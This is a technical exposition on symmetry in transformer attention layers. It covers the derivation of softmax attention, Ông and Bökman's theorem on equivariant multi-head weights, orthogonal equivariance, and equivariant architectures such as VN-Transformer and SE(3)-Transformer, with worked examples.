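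Ma and Ying simplify C₁X + C₂Z to C₁(XZᵀ)X by dropping three things, each for a different reason:

- They drop ZZᵀ because Z is fixed after training. This is sound, since a constant input can become part of the function.
- They drop XXᵀ because it is the identity matrix under a one-hot embedding. That holds only if no token repeats, and "2+2" already breaks it. It also fails after the first layer, where tokens are no longer one-hot. There is a better reason in some cases: if the rows of Z span the embedding space, XZᵀ determines X, and nothing is lost.
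- They drop C₂Z because a combination of constant vectors is "less important" than a combination of tokens. They offer no proof, and their own example tells against it. Without this term the output returns to the span of the tokens, and "2+1" can no longer give "3".

The last omission matters for an actual attention head, whose output is softmax(XMXᵀ) X W_vᵀ W_oᵀ. Let Z contain the rows of W_q, W_k, W_v and W_oᵀ. The scores and the values XW_vᵀ are then functions of XZᵀ, and the last factor W_oᵀ is part of Z. The head's whole output therefore has the form C₂Z, a combination of the columns of W_o with coefficients that depend on the tokens. Only the residual connection, which adds each token to its own update, naturally has the form C₁X. Ma and Ying later put a matrix back as a practical addition for tasks such as translation, where input and output may use different embeddings. Without that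 matrix, the simplified formula describes a head whose OV matrix is the identity.

Next, Ma and Ying impose permutation equivariance on C₁(XZᵀ)X and obtain the two-function form given earlier, with each token replaced by its inner products with the knowledge vectors. This result is a theorem for a fixed number of tokens. Permutation equivariance does not hold for language itself, since word order matters, and they apply the theorem to models that add position information to the tokens beforehand.

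The coefficients could still be arbitrarily complicated functions, different for each n. Ma and Ying narrow them down with a "finite information principle", which requires a model to describe the coefficients with a fixed number of parameters, however long the sequence is. Let Y = XZᵀ, an n × k matrix. They consider sums of products of Y, Yᵀ and parameter matrices of fixed size, followed by a nonlinear function applied to each entry. They argue that a constant or linear term cannot have size n × n without a parameter matrix that grows with n. The simplest remaining term is the quadratic YAYᵀ, which equals the attention scores XW_qᵀW_kXᵀ for a suitable A.

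The principle is reasonable, since every practical model for sequences of varying length obeys it, but the conclusion depends on the class of formulas considered. The Deep Sets result gives n × n matrices of the form aI + b11ᵀ, which need only the two parameters a and b for all n. Another option is linear in Y. For a fixed vector w of length k, the n × n matrix 1(Yw)ᵀ scores each token by its own content, regardless of which token is attending. Both options respect the permutation symmetry and are simpler than a quadratic form. They don't depend on how two tokens relate to each other, but neither symmetry nor finite information requires that they do.

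Ma and Ying start from a particular simple form and leave a more general treatment to future work. They note that softmax falls outside the class they consider because it is not a function of each entry separately. They add that other choices, such as higher-order products or scores that depend on the distance between two tokens, satisfy the principle equally well. The inner-product score and softmax are thus plausible choices for a designer who wants content-dependent weights from few parameters.

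## Which attention weights are equivariant: the theorem for several heads

After settling on softmax attention with inner-product scores, a designer must choose the QK matrix M and the OV matrix R of every head. Suppose the task has a symmetry group G that acts on each token vector by orthogonal matrices, such as the rotations and reflections of a square image patch. With one head, equivariance requires both M and R to commute with the group. Several heads allow further solutions because the group can also exchange the heads. Ông and Bökman found all these solutions and proved that, in general, no single equivariant architecture of the same size contains them all.

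Below, g stands for both an element of G and the orthogonal matrix that represents it, so g sends a token x to gx. Rotating an image also reorders its patches, but only its action on the token vectors restricts M and R.

### One head

A head is equivariant exactly when replacing M by gMg⁻¹ and R by gRg⁻¹ leaves its function unchanged for every g. So we need to know how much of M and R the function determines.

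For one head with a nonzero R, the outputs determine both R and M. If all n tokens equal z, the output is Rz whatever M is, which determines R. If instead the attending token is z and the others are zero, the output is Rz multiplied by eˢ/(n − 1 + eˢ), where s = zᵀMz. This factor increases with s, so the output determines s whenever Rz is not zero. If we replace one of the zeros with another token z′, the output similarly determines zᵀMz′ for almost every z and z′, which is enough to determine M. Equivariance therefore requires gMg⁻¹ = M and gRg⁻¹ = R.

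This is essentially the proof that Ông and Bökman (2026) give in *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)*, though they also allow constant terms in the queries, keys and values. They conclude that if a single ordinary full-size head can compute an equivariant function, so can a single full-size head whose query, key and value maps are themselves equivariant.

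### Heads that the group exchanges

Two heads can be equivariant together even if neither is equivariant alone. Let G contain only the identity and the reflection g that swaps coordinates, (a, b) → (b, a). Let the heads have QK matrices diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1), and let both OV matrices be I. The first head scores tokens by their first coordinates, and the second head by their second coordinates.

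For the tokens (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the first head gives token 1 the output (0.845, 0.578), as in the earlier example. Token 1's second coordinate is zero, so the second head gives it uniform weights and the output (0.667, 0.667). The sum of the two outputs is (1.511, 1.244). After the coordinates of every token are swapped, the first head gives token 1 uniform weights and the second gives it weights 0.422, 0.155 and 0.422. The sum is then (1.244, 1.511), which is the old sum with its coordinates swapped.

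The general theorem groups heads by their QK matrix. For any D × D matrix m, let R_m be the sum of the OV matrices of all heads with QK matrix m, or zero if there are none. With at least three tokens, Ông and Bökman prove that the layer is equivariant if and only if

R_(gmg⁻¹) = g R_m g⁻¹ for every g in G and every matrix m.

The condition requires that if a head cluster has QK matrix m and a nonzero total OV matrix, there is also a cluster with the transformed QK matrix, whose total OV matrix is the transform of the first cluster's. When the group acts differently on inputs and outputs, the output action replaces the g on the left of R_m. Equivariance at a single output token implies this condition, which in turn implies equivariance at every token.

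If a cluster's OV matrices sum to zero, the cluster contributes nothing to the output, so the condition doesn't restrict its QK matrix. Ông and Bökman call such a cluster dead. The group permutes the remaining clusters, which fall into orbits. The table below shows the main possibilities for two heads and a two-element group.

| Arrangement | QK matrices | OV matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Each head symmetric by itself | M₁ and M₂ differ, and both commute with g | R₁ and R₂ both commute with g |
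| Heads are mirror images | M₂ = gM₁g⁻¹, different from M₁ | R₂ = gR₁g⁻¹ |
| Both heads in one cluster | M₁ = M₂, which commutes with g | R₁ + R₂ commutes with g |
| Second head dead | M₁ commutes with g, M₂ is arbitrary | R₁ commutes with g, R₂ = 0 |

When the heads form one cluster, R₁ and R₂ need not be symmetric individually. For the coordinate swap, R₁ = diag(1, 0) and R₂ = diag(0, 1) are allowed because their sum is I.

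The number of arrangements grows quickly. For three heads and the group of six rotations of a hexagon, Ông and Bökman count 33 ways to divide the heads into clusters, mark some as dead and have the group permute the rest. If the group G is finite, the size of each orbit divides |G|, the number of its members. In an orbit of the full size |G|, one cluster can have arbitrary weights, and these determine the weights of the others in the orbit. In a smaller orbit, some members of G besides the identity leave a given cluster in place, and its matrices must commute with those members. A connected group such as SO(D) cannot exchange clusters, because a continuous motion cannot jump between finitely many QK matrices.

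### Why the theorem needs three tokens

With several heads, the layer's function determines less about the weights than with one head. To see how much it determines, let n − 1 tokens equal x and the last equal x + y, and consider the output for a token equal to x. Head h contributes R_h x + φ(xᵀM_h y) R_h y, where φ(s) = eˢ/(n − 1 + eˢ). The outputs when all tokens are equal determine the sum of the R_h x, so we can subtract it.

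Now fix y and let x = tu, where u is a fixed direction and t is a number. With c_h = uᵀM_h y, what remains is

Σ_h φ(c_h t) R_h y.

Its k-th derivative at t = 0 is φ⁽ᵏ⁾(0) Σ_h c_hᵏ R_h y. If no derivative of φ vanishes at zero, the function determines Σ_h c_hᵏ R_h y for every k. Heads with the same QK matrix m have the same c_h, so only the sum R_m of their OV matrices appears. For almost every y and u, heads with different QK matrices have different c_h. The sums for k = 0, 1, 2, … then form a linear system with a unique solution, which gives R_m y for every QK matrix m.

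Ông and Bökman prove that the derivatives are never zero when n is at least three, by relating them to a well-studied family of polynomials whose only possible rational roots are 1 and −1. When n = 2, φ(s) − ½ is an odd function, so its even derivatives are zero. The equations are then the same for a head and for one with M and R both negated, up to a term that does not depend on the scores.

This failure allows equivariant layers that violate the theorem's condition. Let g change the sign of the second coordinate. Take one head that scores tokens x and y by x₁y₂ and puts the weighted average of the second coordinates into the first output coordinate. Add a head that subtracts their plain average. If two tokens have second coordinates p and q, and the attending token has first coordinate t, the output is

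(φ(t(p − q)) − ½)(p − q).

Changing the signs of p and q flips the sign of both factors and leaves their product unchanged, as equivariance requires. But g turns the first head's QK matrix into its negative, and no head in the layer has that matrix. The equivariance is a coincidence that holds for two tokens and fails for three. With t = 1 and second coordinates 1, 0 and 0, the output is 0.243 before the sign change and 0.178 after it.

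The proof also shows that, for three or more tokens, two attention layers compute the same function exactly when they have the same R_m for every m, even if they have different numbers of heads. Any attention layer that computes the same function as the coordinate-swap example must therefore have diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1) among its QK matrices. Neither matrix commutes with the swap, so no layer made only of individually symmetric heads can compute that function.

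*Generic Fibers and Functional Dimension of Multi-Head Attention* (2026) had proved a similar uniqueness result for generic weights, meaning all weights outside a negligible exceptional set. Such weights are unique up to renumbering the heads and changing the bases inside each product of two weight matrices. Layers whose heads share a QK matrix are among the exceptions. Ông and Bökman need to include these layers because their count of equivariant families depends on knowing every equivariant layer.

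### Two ways to build the symmetry in

The most direct design makes each head equivariant on its own. To find the matrices that commute with G, we split the token space into irreducible representations, which are subspaces that G maps to themselves and that contain no smaller nonzero subspace of this kind. By Schur's lemma, an equivariant linear map cannot mix irreducible representations of different types.

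The group D_4 consists of the four rotations and four reflections of a square. It has four one-dimensional types and one two-dimensional type. It permutes eight numbers, one for each of its members. This action, the regular representation, contains each one-dimensional type once and the two-dimensional type twice. A general 8 × 8 matrix has 64 free entries and takes 64 multiplications to apply. An equivariant one has 8 free entries and, in the right basis, takes 12 multiplications.

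Nordström, Edstedt and colleagues (2025) used this structure in *Quick ViTs* to build image transformers whose equivariant linear layers need 5.33 times fewer operations than ordinary ones. The group preserves the inner products of queries and keys, so each head keeps its attention weights. With the large ViT-H architecture, they reduced total operations by 40% and matched the ordinary model's accuracy on the ImageNet-1K dataset. They tested a version with full symmetry and one that drops the symmetry in its later layers. Speed does not always improve as much as the operation count, because graphics processors also spend time moving data.

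*Platonic Transformers* (Islam, Anand and colleagues, 2025) instead starts with a head whose weights are free and adds a transformed copy for every member of the group. The copy for g applies the same query and key matrices to g⁻¹x, so its QK matrix is gMg⁻¹. Its OV matrix is gRg⁻¹. Transforming the tokens moves the attention patterns from one head to another, so no head needs any symmetry of its own.

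The name refers to the groups used in three dimensions, which are the 12 rotations of a tetrahedron, the 24 of an octahedron and the 60 of an icosahedron. Each copy works in its own reference frame. The model first expresses vectors, such as velocities, in every frame and repeats direction-free quantities in all of them. It also expresses positions in each frame before applying rotary encoding, which makes the model equivariant to translations too. A model with 12 heads tied by the tetrahedral group performs the same operations as an ordinary transformer with 12 heads, but has one twelfth as many free parameters in its linear layers.

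Islam and colleagues compared tied and untied models with the same amount of computation. On CIFAR-10 image classification, the untied model had 85.1 million parameters and an accuracy of 91.65%. Tying the heads by the six symmetries of a triangle reduced the parameters to 14.2 million and raised accuracy to 92.78%. CIFAR-10 images have a natural upright orientation, so this gain does not come from a symmetry of the task. Islam and colleagues attribute it to reusing weights for edges and shapes in different orientations. Having fewer parameters may also have helped, since the comparison holds computation fixed but not model size. On a protein simulation, where physics has no preferred direction, tying the heads by the tetrahedral group reduced the mean squared error for the protein's backbone from 2.11 to 1.80.

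Adding the scores from all the frames before the softmax converts one design into the other. Every copy then uses the same attention weights, and those weights no longer change when the tokens rotate. Islam and colleagues keep the scores separate because attention weights that depend on orientation can express more.

Ông and Bökman know of no implementation between these two extremes, though the theorem allows many. For example, the group can exchange four heads while two others are each symmetric on their own. This arrangement emerged during training in their vector-field experiment.

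### Why one architecture cannot contain every solution

No single set of free parameters covers every equivariant layer the theorem lists, because M and R have limited rank. This is true even when every head is symmetric on its own.

Suppose g changes the sign of the second coordinate of a plane, and a head has dimension 1, so its matrices have rank at most 1. The matrices that commute with g are the diagonal matrices diag(a, b), and the rank limit leaves only those with a = 0 or b = 0. These form two lines that meet at zero. If a and b are polynomials in free parameters, the rank limit requires their product to be zero for all parameter values. A product of two polynomials is zero everywhere only if one of the factors is, so the parameters cover at most one of the two lines.

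Kohn, Sattelberger and Shahverdi (2023), in *Geometry of Linear Neural Networks*, found this splitting in networks without attention or nonlinearities. One of their examples is a linear map on 3 × 3 images that has rank at most 3 and is equivariant to 90-degree rotations. The nine-dimensional space of images contains three copies of the type that rotation leaves fixed, two copies of the type whose sign it reverses and two copies of a plane that it turns. A rank of 3 can consist of:

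- three fixed directions,
- two fixed directions and one that reverses,
- one fixed direction and two that reverse,
- a plane and one fixed direction, or
- a plane and one direction that reverses.

The equivariant maps thus form five separate families, and a network can cover at most one of them. Moving from one family to another requires lowering the rank along the way.

In attention, every head makes such a choice twice, once for its QK matrix and once for its OV matrix. Let c be the number of ways to fill the d_h dimensions of a head with irreducible representations from the token space so that nothing more fits. For a finite group that acts in the same way on inputs and outputs, Ông and Bökman prove that covering every equivariant layer with H heads takes at least

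c^(2H) / H!

equivariant architectures. The factorial accounts for renumbering the heads. The bound counts only layers in which every head is symmetric alone, so the true number may be larger.

For example, let D_4 act on eight-dimensional tokens by the regular representation, and suppose there are four heads of dimension 2. A head can contain two of the four one-dimensional types, which gives six choices, or one copy of the two-dimensional type. So c = 7, and the bound is 7⁸/4!, or about 240,000. A single head with the full dimension D has c = 1, so the bound is 1, which agrees with the theorem that a single full-size head loses nothing.

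For a more realistic size, Ông and Bökman take tokens of width 768, made of 96 copies of the regular representation, and eight heads of dimension 96. There are 2,000,425 ways to fill each head. Raising this number to the 16th power and dividing by 8! gives a bound of about 1.6 × 10⁹⁶ architectures. With the number of heads fixed at eight, the bound grows as the 64th power of the width.

The result applies to architectures whose weights are polynomial functions of their free parameters, which include the usual ways of sharing weights and imposing linear constraints. The assumption matters because a non-polynomial function can reach parts of both lines in the two-line example. Setting a = max(λ, 0) and b = max(−λ, 0) reaches half of each line with a single parameter λ, although training would still have to pass through the zero matrix to move from one line to the other.

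### How much the choice of family matters

The huge number of families does not measure how much accuracy a designer gives up by choosing one. Two families may differ only in that one head has 24 copies of some type where another has 23, and layers of low enough rank belong to many families at once. Ông and Bökman do not say how well a layer from one family can approximate a layer from another.

They did test a small case by training some layers to imitate others. D_4 acted on the eight-dimensional tokens by its regular representation, and each layer had two heads of dimension 4. They built six equivariant models. In three, each head was symmetric on its own, and in the other three, reflections exchanged the heads while rotations left each in place. The three models in each set differed in which irreducible representations the heads contained.

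Ông and Bökman used each of the six equivariant models in turn as a teacher with random weights. They then trained all six equivariant models and one unconstrained model for 4,000 steps to reproduce the teacher's outputs on sequences of ten random tokens, and recorded the best of five runs for each teacher-student pair. The unconstrained model learned to imitate all six teachers, but the equivariant models generally learned only from a teacher in their own family. In the two exceptions, the student contained every type of irreducible representation that the teacher had.

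This confirms that the families can compute very different functions, but the set-up favours large differences. A randomly chosen teacher almost always uses the full rank of its family, and a four-dimensional head has little room for several types at once, whereas a 96-dimensional head can hold some of each.

Ông and Bökman's vision-transformer paper reports contrary evidence from small classifiers of aerial photographs with 90-degree rotational symmetry. It compares "coupled" attention, in which every head contains all types of irreducible representation in equal proportion, with "irrep-wise" attention, in which each head contains only one type. These designs belong to different families, but their accuracy was almost the same, with a marginal advantage for the irrep-wise version. The models had at most half a million parameters and performed a single task, so this result doesn't settle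 whether the choice matters in larger models. Still, it suggests that a real task may be less sensitive to the choice than imitation of a random layer.

### A larger model that covers every family

A designer who does not want to choose can use a larger layer. For any function F of the tokens, the group average

F̄(x₁, …, x_n) = (1/|G|) Σ_g g F(g⁻¹x₁, …, g⁻¹x_n)

is equivariant. If F is already equivariant, every term in the sum is the same and F̄ = F. Averaging an unconstrained attention layer with H heads therefore gives an architecture that is always equivariant and that can compute every equivariant function the original layer could.

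The average is itself an attention layer. Each original head, with matrices M and R, becomes |G| heads, one for each g in G, with matrices gMg⁻¹ and gRg⁻¹/|G|. This is the Platonic construction applied to H free heads, whereas a Platonic layer with H heads in total has only H/|G| free ones. If an original head is symmetric on its own, its copies are identical and form one cluster that acts as a single head.

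For D_4 and eight heads, the covering layer has 64 heads. Ông and Bökman point out that it has as many free parameters as the unconstrained layer, but takes |G| times as many operations, plus the work of transforming the weights. A designer can therefore keep all the equivariant functions by using more computation. Choosing one family at the original width can lose some of these functions, but it can also reduce computation, as in *Quick ViTs*. The group average gives only an upper limit on the number of heads needed, and nobody has yet worked out the minimum for a practical case such as the one with width 768.

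### Blocks, deep networks and approximate symmetry

The theorem covers a single attention layer. In a deep network, the designer knows how the group acts on the network's input and output, but the action on the hidden layers is not given in advance. A network can be equivariant as a whole even if some of its layers are not.

Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, rule this out for identifiable networks. A network is identifiable if parameter settings that give the same function differ only by symmetries of the hidden layers, such as renumbering heads, at least after removing redundant parts of the network. If an identifiable network is equivariant from end to end, there are group actions on its hidden layers that make every layer equivariant. The proof doesn't show which actions these are.

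It is not known whether deep softmax attention meets the condition. *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention* (Henry, Marchetti and Kohn, 2025) works out which parameters give the same function in softmax-free attention networks of any depth. The same question is open for networks with softmax. The result of Shahverdi and colleagues also leaves out residual connections, which nearly all transformers have.

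Another difficulty is that the two layers in the feed-forward part of a transformer block can be equivariant together even when they are not equivariant individually. The usual activation functions, ReLU and GELU, satisfy σ(x) − σ(−x) = x, so two neurons with opposite weights can pass a signal through unchanged, as if there were no nonlinearity.

Shahverdi and colleagues observed this in small networks that they trained to reproduce images, with a penalty for responding differently to mirrored images. They looked for a linear map from the hidden vector of an image to that of its mirror image. After the first nonlinearity, the best such map had a median relative error of 0.40 when that nonlinearity was GELU and 0.029 when it was tanh, which does not satisfy the identity. After the next linear layer, the errors were 0.11 and 0.022. Much of the symmetry in the GELU network appears only when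 two linear layers act together, so a theorem for whole transformer blocks cannot simply require each layer to be equivariant.

The theorem also assumes exact equivariance, whereas trained networks are at best approximately equivariant. A useful extension would bound the distance between a layer's weights and the nearest exactly equivariant weights in terms of the equivariance error in its outputs. Ông and Bökman do not give such a bound, but they suggest that it might explain the nearly symmetric groups of heads in their modular-addition experiment, whose sizes are impossible for true orbits.

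## Orthogonal equivariance: the weights that remain

The theorem for several heads covers any group that acts on the token vectors by orthogonal matrices. The largest such group is O(D), the group of all rotations and reflections of the embedding space. Equivariance to O(D) leaves almost none of an attention head's weights free, so working architectures rotate small vectors inside each token instead, which leaves far more weights free.

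### Two numbers per head

Suppose a matrix M commutes with every orthogonal matrix. The orthogonal matrix S_i flips the sign of coordinate i and leaves the others unchanged. Since M commutes with S_i, S_i M S_i = M. If j differs from i, M_ij has the opposite sign in S_i M S_i, so it must be zero and M is diagonal. M also commutes with the matrix that swaps coordinates i and j, so M_ii = M_jj. Hence M = aI for some number a. This is a case of Schur's lemma, which implies that an equivariant map from an irreducible representation to itself is usually a multiple of the identity.

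A single head with a nonzero OV matrix must therefore have M = aI and R = bI. For several heads, Ông and Bökman showed that a connected group leaves every live cluster in place, so rotations cannot exchange clusters, though reflections might. The QK matrix of each live cluster must therefore commute with all rotations, but perhaps not with reflections.

If D is at least 3, commuting with rotations is enough to give M = aI. Instead of reversing coordinate i alone, we reverse i together with a third coordinate k, which is a rotation and still changes the sign of M_ij. A 90-degree rotation in the plane of coordinates i and j then shows that the diagonal entries are equal. Since aI also commutes with reflections, these cannot exchange clusters either, and the total OV matrix of each cluster must be bI. The whole layer is

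f(X)_i = Σ_h b_h Σ_j softmax_j(a_h x_iᵀx_j) x_j.

The number a_h sets how much extra weight a head gives to tokens similar to the attending one. In the earlier three-token example, token 1 gives the perpendicular token (0, 1) a weight of 0.155 when a = 1 and 0.009 when a = 4. When a = −1, less similar tokens get more weight, and the perpendicular token's weight is 0.576.

### The plane as an exception

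In two dimensions, the 90-degree rotation J, which sends (p, q) to (−q, p), commutes with all rotations, as does every matrix aI + cJ. A reflection g turns J into −J, so it can exchange a head that has M = aI + cJ with one that has M = aI − cJ. Their OV matrices are then bI + eJ and bI − eJ, respectively. The pair has four free numbers (a, b, c and e), still two per head.

The score xᵀJy is positive when y lies clockwise from x and negative when it lies anticlockwise. A head with M = J prefers tokens on one side of the attending token, and its partner with M = −J prefers those on the other side. Reflection exchanges the two sides. With R = I for both heads, the three-token example gives these outputs for token 1:

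| Tokens | Head with M = J | Head with M = −J | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | (0.788, 0.424) | (0.578, 0.845) | (1.366, 1.269) |
| (1, 0), (0, −1), (1, −1) | (0.578, −0.845) | (0.788, −0.424) | (1.366, −1.269) |

Neither head is equivariant to the reflection on its own, but their sum is.

### Small heads can only average

This report deduces the following result for ordinary multi-head attention from Ông and Bökman's theorem; their paper does not state it. A QK matrix has rank at most the head dimension d_h, whereas aI has rank D unless a = 0. If d_h < D, exact equivariance to O(D) therefore requires M = 0 in every live cluster. The same holds in the plane, where aI + cJ has determinant a² + c² and so has full rank unless a = c = 0.

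With M = 0, every token attends equally to all tokens. All live heads belong to one cluster, so only the sum of their OV matrices matters. This sum can have full rank even though each term cannot. For example, each head can copy its own block of d_h coordinates, and together the heads copy the whole vector. The layer returns b times the average token at every position. If the heads together have fewer than D dimensions, b must be zero too.

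In a typical layer of width 768 with 12 heads of dimension 64, the four kinds of weight matrix contain 2,359,296 entries, and exact equivariance leaves only one number, b. Since outputs stay in the span of the inputs, as shown earlier, an equivariant feed-forward part, which acts on one token at a time, can only rescale each token by a factor that depends on the token's length. If RMSNorm has already given all tokens the same length, this factor is a constant.

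Approximate equivariance is less restrictive. If W_q and W_k are the same random 64 × 768 matrix, with entries of variance 1/64, the score is a noisy estimate of the inner product xᵀy. The typical error is 1/√64 = 0.125 for perpendicular tokens of length 1, so the head can still attend selectively while being nearly equivariant.

### Many small vectors in each token

In most applications, the rotations that matter act on physical space, not the whole embedding space. Rotating a molecule, for example, rotates its velocity and force vectors, which have three coordinates each. We can let each token x_i hold C vectors v_i1, …, v_iC of dimension d, called channels, so that D = Cd. A matrix Q in O(d) then acts on every channel in the same way.

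Divide M into a C × C grid of blocks, each of size d × d. M commutes with this action exactly when each block commutes with Q, so by the argument above each block is a multiple of the identity. In symbols,

M = A ⊗ I_d,

where A is any C × C matrix and the notation means that each entry A_ce is replaced by the block A_ce I_d. The OV matrix has the same form, R = B ⊗ I_d. With C = 1 this is the earlier result. For width 768 and d = 3 there are 256 channels, so A has 65,536 entries, compared with 589,824 in an unrestricted M. In general, equivariance divides the number of entries by d².

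The score of tokens i and j becomes

x_iᵀMx_j = Σ_c Σ_e A_ce v_icᵀv_je,

a weighted sum of inner products between the channels of one token and those of the other. For example, suppose channel 1 holds a particle's velocity and channel 2 the force on it. If A_12 = 1 and all other entries are zero, each particle attends to particles on which the force points along its own velocity. The OV matrix then mixes whole vectors without mixing their coordinates.

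The rank limit is also less strict. The rank of A ⊗ I_d is d times the rank of A, so when d = 3, a head of dimension 64 allows A to have rank up to 21. The head leaves one of its 64 dimensions unused but can still attend selectively.

In *VN-Transformer*, Assaad, Downey and colleagues (2022) built this attention for three-dimensional point clouds. They call the channels "vector neurons", after an earlier framework that replaces each number in a hidden layer with a vector. *VNT-Net* (2022) gives a short proof that the same kind of attention is equivariant to rotations in any number of dimensions. Assaad and colleagues stress that their design is equivariant for arbitrary weight matrices. This is true of the small matrices A that mix channels, while the full weight matrices have the form A ⊗ I_3, which is exactly what Schur's lemma allows. For d of at least 3, the theorem for several heads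 shows that softmax attention on such tokens has no other equivariant form.

The plane (d = 2) is again an exception, because a head can have M = A ⊗ I_2 + E ⊗ J if a partner head has the same A and the opposite E.

### Scalars beside vectors

Many properties of a particle, such as its mass, charge or chemical element, do not change under rotation. A token can hold these as scalar channels alongside its vectors. Suppose a block N of M sends vectors to scalars. Equivariance requires N's output to stay the same under any rotation or reflection of the vectors. Reversing all the vectors changes the sign of the output, so N must be zero. The block that sends scalars to vectors is zero for the same reason. If equivariance is required only for rotations, both blocks are still zero when d is at least 2, because no nonzero vector stays fixed under every rotation.

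M therefore consists of a free matrix M_s for the scalars and a block A ⊗ I_d for the vectors. With s_i for the scalars of token i, the score is

s_iᵀM_s s_j + Σ_c Σ_e A_ce v_icᵀv_je.

The scalars and vectors still influence each other through the softmax, because both parts of the score determine the attention weights, and the head uses the same attention weights to gather scalars and vectors. For instance, a charge can affect which forces a token collects, even though no learned weight connects the charge directly to a vector.

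The designer must also decide how to divide each head between scalars and vectors. A head of dimension 64 can hold 64 scalars, 61 scalars and one vector, and so on up to one scalar and 21 vectors. The QK matrix alone therefore has 22 possible divisions, which are an instance of the separate families in the previous section.

Assaad and colleagues tested how much it helps to let scalars into attention. They marked 30 points in each 3D shape of the ModelNet40 dataset and made the size of the marked region depend on the shape's class. Because every shape had the same number of marks, the marks were useful only in combination with the positions. Without the marks, the model classified 90.8% of shapes correctly. Adding them after the equivariant layers gave 91.0%, and feeding them into attention with the positions gave 95.4%.

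### Normalisation, nonlinearities and biases

RMSNorm is equivariant except for its learned gains, which scale each coordinate separately. Using one gain per vector instead preserves equivariance, since this is a special case of A ⊗ I_d.

LayerNorm's mean subtraction is not orthogonally equivariant. According to *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026), it commutes only with orthogonal matrices that map the all-ones vector to itself or its negative. But subtracting the average *vector* across channels would be equivariant, because it does not mix the coordinates of a vector.

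The VN-Transformer applies ordinary LayerNorm to the lengths of the vectors and keeps each vector on its original line. With the default gains and biases, lengths of 1 and 3 become −1 and 1, so a vector shorter than average reverses direction. This is strange, but the layer is still equivariant because orthogonal transformations leave the lengths unchanged.

Elementwise activations fail more seriously. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, leaves (1, 0) unchanged but sends the rotated vector (−1, 0) to zero. Choosing different axes does not help. Pacini, Dong and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Characterization Theorem for Equivariant Networks with Point-wise Activations* that if a compact group's action on a feature space commutes with an elementwise activation that is not affine (a linear function plus a constant), then, after a suitable rescaling of the axes, the group's matrices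 must permute the coordinates, possibly with changes of sign. There are finitely many such matrices, so a connected group, such as the group of rotations, cannot move continuously from one to another and must leave every feature unchanged. A network with such activations can be rotation invariant but cannot return a direction.

The theorem applies to exact equivariance and features with finitely many coordinates. It does not rule out finite groups that permute coordinates, which is one attraction of designs such as the Platonic Transformer.

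An equivariant nonlinearity can multiply each vector by an invariant number. Some networks compute this number from the vector's length, for example to shorten every vector by 1 and set those shorter than 1 to zero. Others use a gate, which multiplies the vector by the sigmoid of a scalar channel. Scalars can pass through any activation. *SE(3)-Transformers* (Fuchs, Fischer and colleagues, 2020) offers a more flexible option, in which a small network takes the inner products between all channels of a token and returns the entries of a matrix A that mixes these channels. A varies from token to token but is invariant because the inner products are.

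A bias on a scalar doesn't break equivariance, but a bias u on a vector would have to satisfy Qu = u for every rotation Q, so it must be zero. Learned vectors that enter a transformer as extra tokens also break equivariance, because their direction stays fixed when the data rotate. To summarise a large point cloud with a small set of tokens, Assaad and colleagues therefore computed the tokens from the average of the input instead of learning them directly. This reduced 1,024 tokens to 32 and roughly doubled training speed, but lowered accuracy by about 1.7%.

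Assaad and colleagues broke the rule on biases because, without them, vectors near zero caused numerical underflow on the hardware used for training. They added a bias of length ε to each of the C′ output vectors of a linear layer and proved that the layer then deviates from exact equivariance by at most 2ε√C′. For ε = 10⁻⁶ and 256 vectors, that is 0.000032. The bias raised accuracy on ModelNet40 from 88.5% to 90.8% and reduced the average error in predicting vehicle positions from 4.91 to 3.95. Later layers can amplify the deviation from equivariance, and the paper bounds its growth in terms of how much each layer can stretch differences between inputs. This factor has not been determined for attention, so the bound cannot be calculated for the whole network.

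### Features of higher degree

Scalars and vectors are the first two of an infinite series of irreducible representations of the rotations of three-dimensional space. The representation of degree ℓ has 2ℓ + 1 coordinates. Degree 0 is a scalar, degree 1 a vector, and degree 2 has five coordinates, enough to describe how an ellipsoid is stretched and in which directions. Schur's lemma again forbids M from mixing degrees and leaves one free channel-mixing matrix for each degree. For tokens of width 768, the possibilities include the following:

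| Content of each token | Form of M | Free entries |
|---|---|---|
| 768 numbers with no required symmetry | arbitrary | 589,824 |
| One vector of dimension 768 | aI | 1 |
| 256 vectors of dimension 3 | A ⊗ I_3 | 65,536 |
| 192 scalars and 192 vectors of dimension 3 | M_s and A ⊗ I_3 | 73,728 |
| 48 features of each degree from 0 to 3 | a free 48 × 48 matrix per degree | 9,216 |

Higher-degree features represent finer angular detail. Suppose an atom has four identical neighbours at the corners of a square centred on it. The vectors to them sum to zero, so the sum doesn't show how they are arranged. Summing degree-2 features of these vectors is enough to identify the plane of the square, but identifying how the square is rotated within that plane requires degree 4.

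Higher-degree features let a layer of simple pairwise sums retain information that it would otherwise lose. They are not strictly necessary for vector outputs, because the formula C(XXᵀ)X already covers every orthogonally equivariant function.

Fuchs and colleagues built the SE(3)-Transformer on features of this kind. SE(3) is the group of rotations and translations of three-dimensional space. Queries and keys contain features of several degrees. The attention score is the inner product of a query and a key, which is invariant because rotations act on each degree by orthogonal matrices. The values are equivariant, so their sum with invariant weights is too.

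The value matrices can mix degrees because they depend on the relative position r of the two points and so rotate with the data, whereas Schur's lemma applies to constant matrices. For example, a scalar charge times r is a vector, and a velocity's inner product with r is a scalar. A vector v can contribute v itself, the cross product r × v and (rᵀv)r, and the network learns how much of each to use at each distance. When r is zero, only a multiple of v remains, as Schur's lemma requires. In a simulation of charged particles, the relative equivariance error of the predicted positions was 3.2 × 10⁻⁷, about the size of rounding error, compared with 0.167 for an ordinary attention model.

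This argument does not require the score to be an inner product. *Equiformer* (Liao and Smidt, 2022) instead used a small neural network to compute the score from invariant features, and also made the values nonlinear. High degrees still took too much computation, because the work of combining features of all degrees up to L grows as L⁶. *EquiformerV2* (2023) reduced this to L³ by first rotating each pair of atoms to a standard direction, so that the remaining computation has to respect only rotations about that direction.

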